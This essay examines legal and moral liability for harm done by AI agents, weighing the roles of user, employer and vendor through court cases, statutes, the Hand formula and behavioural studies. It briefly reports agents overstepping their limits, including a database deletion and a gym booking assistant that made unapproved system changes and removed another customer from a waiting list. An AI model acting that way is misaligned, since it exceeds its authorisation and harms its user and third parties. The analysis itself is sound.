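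In a case decided in 2024, Air Canada suggested to a British Columbia tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about 812 Canadian dollars. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but the reasoning is hard to fault, since the airline had put the chatbot on its own website.

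A similar idea has been law in California since January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, but can still argue that somebody else was at fault. The law leaves open the harder question of how to divide responsibility among the user, the employer and the vendor.

People have long relied on lawyers, company directors and others who know more than they do and use their own judgment. The usual safeguards are to reward good work, monitor it, and punish disloyalty. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that these safeguards may fail with AI agents, because agents work at great speed and scale and their decisions are hard to interpret. He calls for new infrastructure to make agents' actions visible and to support liability for the harm they cause.

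#### The user

Maria chose the task and started the agent, so making her answer for the result gives her a reason to check it. Many open-source projects have adopted a version of this rule. Rahman and colleagues cite a study that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74% required a human to be involved. Some projects explicitly require the person submitting the code to understand and maintain it.

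The rule is fair when the user can check the work and had a real choice. It is less fair when an employer expects Maria to supervise 300 actions a day or gives her an agent with permissions she can't see. Amazon's "user error" explanation of the Cost Explorer outage raises this problem, because an engineer who uses a role that is broader than intended may not have set it up.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest person can take the blame even if they had little control. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to take control in a confusing situation. Much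 of the public discussion afterwards focused on their errors.

A permission prompt can put an engineer in a similar position. After working alone for an hour, the agent asks the engineer to approve an action, and the engineer has ten seconds and one line of text to go on. If the action deletes the database, the engineer's name is on the approval. A company can avoid blaming the engineer unfairly by holding people responsible only for what they could have understood and changed, which is already roughly the standard in blameless review.

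#### The employer

Holding the employer responsible by default makes the most sense, because it decides whether to use the agent, what access to give it, how many actions each person supervises, and whether anyone reads the logs. It can also buy insurance and compensate customers, which Maria can't. New Business advises organizations to decide, before connecting an agent to real data, who owns it, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it. Writing down those names in advance makes it harder for the company to pick a scapegoat after an incident.

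American judges have a rough test for whether someone took enough care. Under the Hand formula, from a 1947 case about a drifting barge, a party is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

*B* < *pL*

Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *p* is the chance of the harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that an agent deletes the database, causing a $500,000 loss, and that separate backups would prevent the whole loss for $2,000 a year. The expected loss is $10,000 a year, which is more than the backups cost, so a company that skips them is negligent.

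The test does not depend on whether the agent fears punishment. Liability can work by changing the behavior of whoever could have bought backups or narrowed the agent's role. It works badly when the victim is too small to sue, or when nobody can prove what happened, which is another reason to keep good records.

#### The vendor

Sometimes the employer couldn't have prevented the failure at a reasonable cost. It can't retrain the model or inspect its internal workings, and it sees only its own accidents, while the vendor may see the same fault at hundreds of customers. PocketOS, for example, could have kept separate backups, but only Railway could delay deletions for every customer at once.

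Vendors' contracts often cap what a business customer can recover. A revised European Union directive on product liability, which member countries must put into national law by December 9, 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. But it compensates only individuals, and it excludes the destruction of data they use professionally. A company that lost its production database would therefore have to rely on its contract or on ordinary negligence law.

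Harm to outsiders is the least settled of these cases. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted a news report about an AI assistant that a gym customer had asked to book classes. The assistant made unapproved changes in the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's approval. It couldn't reverse the removal. The person who lost the place had no contract with the assistant's user or its vendor, and may never have found out why.

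#### Calling an agent an employee

Some companies give agents job titles and places on the organization chart. This could encourage managers to give each agent a supervisor and a defined job, which would be useful. It could also let people feel that the agent is responsible for a mistake.

Some evidence for the second effect comes from *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020), which asked people about a picture made with AI. Participants divided credit and responsibility differently among the system, the artist and the technologists when the researchers described the AI as an agent instead of a tool. However, they were judging strangers' work rather than their own.

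In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants earned more for reporting higher rolls of a die. Some could delegate the reporting by giving a machine a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, which let them profit from a lie without telling it themselves. About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only 12% to 16% were when they could delegate in this way.

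Neither experiment involved engineers or compared job titles, so the effect of the word "employee" on people who run production systems is uncertain. The dice experiment suggests that the form of the instruction may matter more than the title. An engineer who tells an agent to "get the site back up, whatever it takes" lets the agent choose the methods, and may feel less responsible for them than an engineer who had to name each server to restart.
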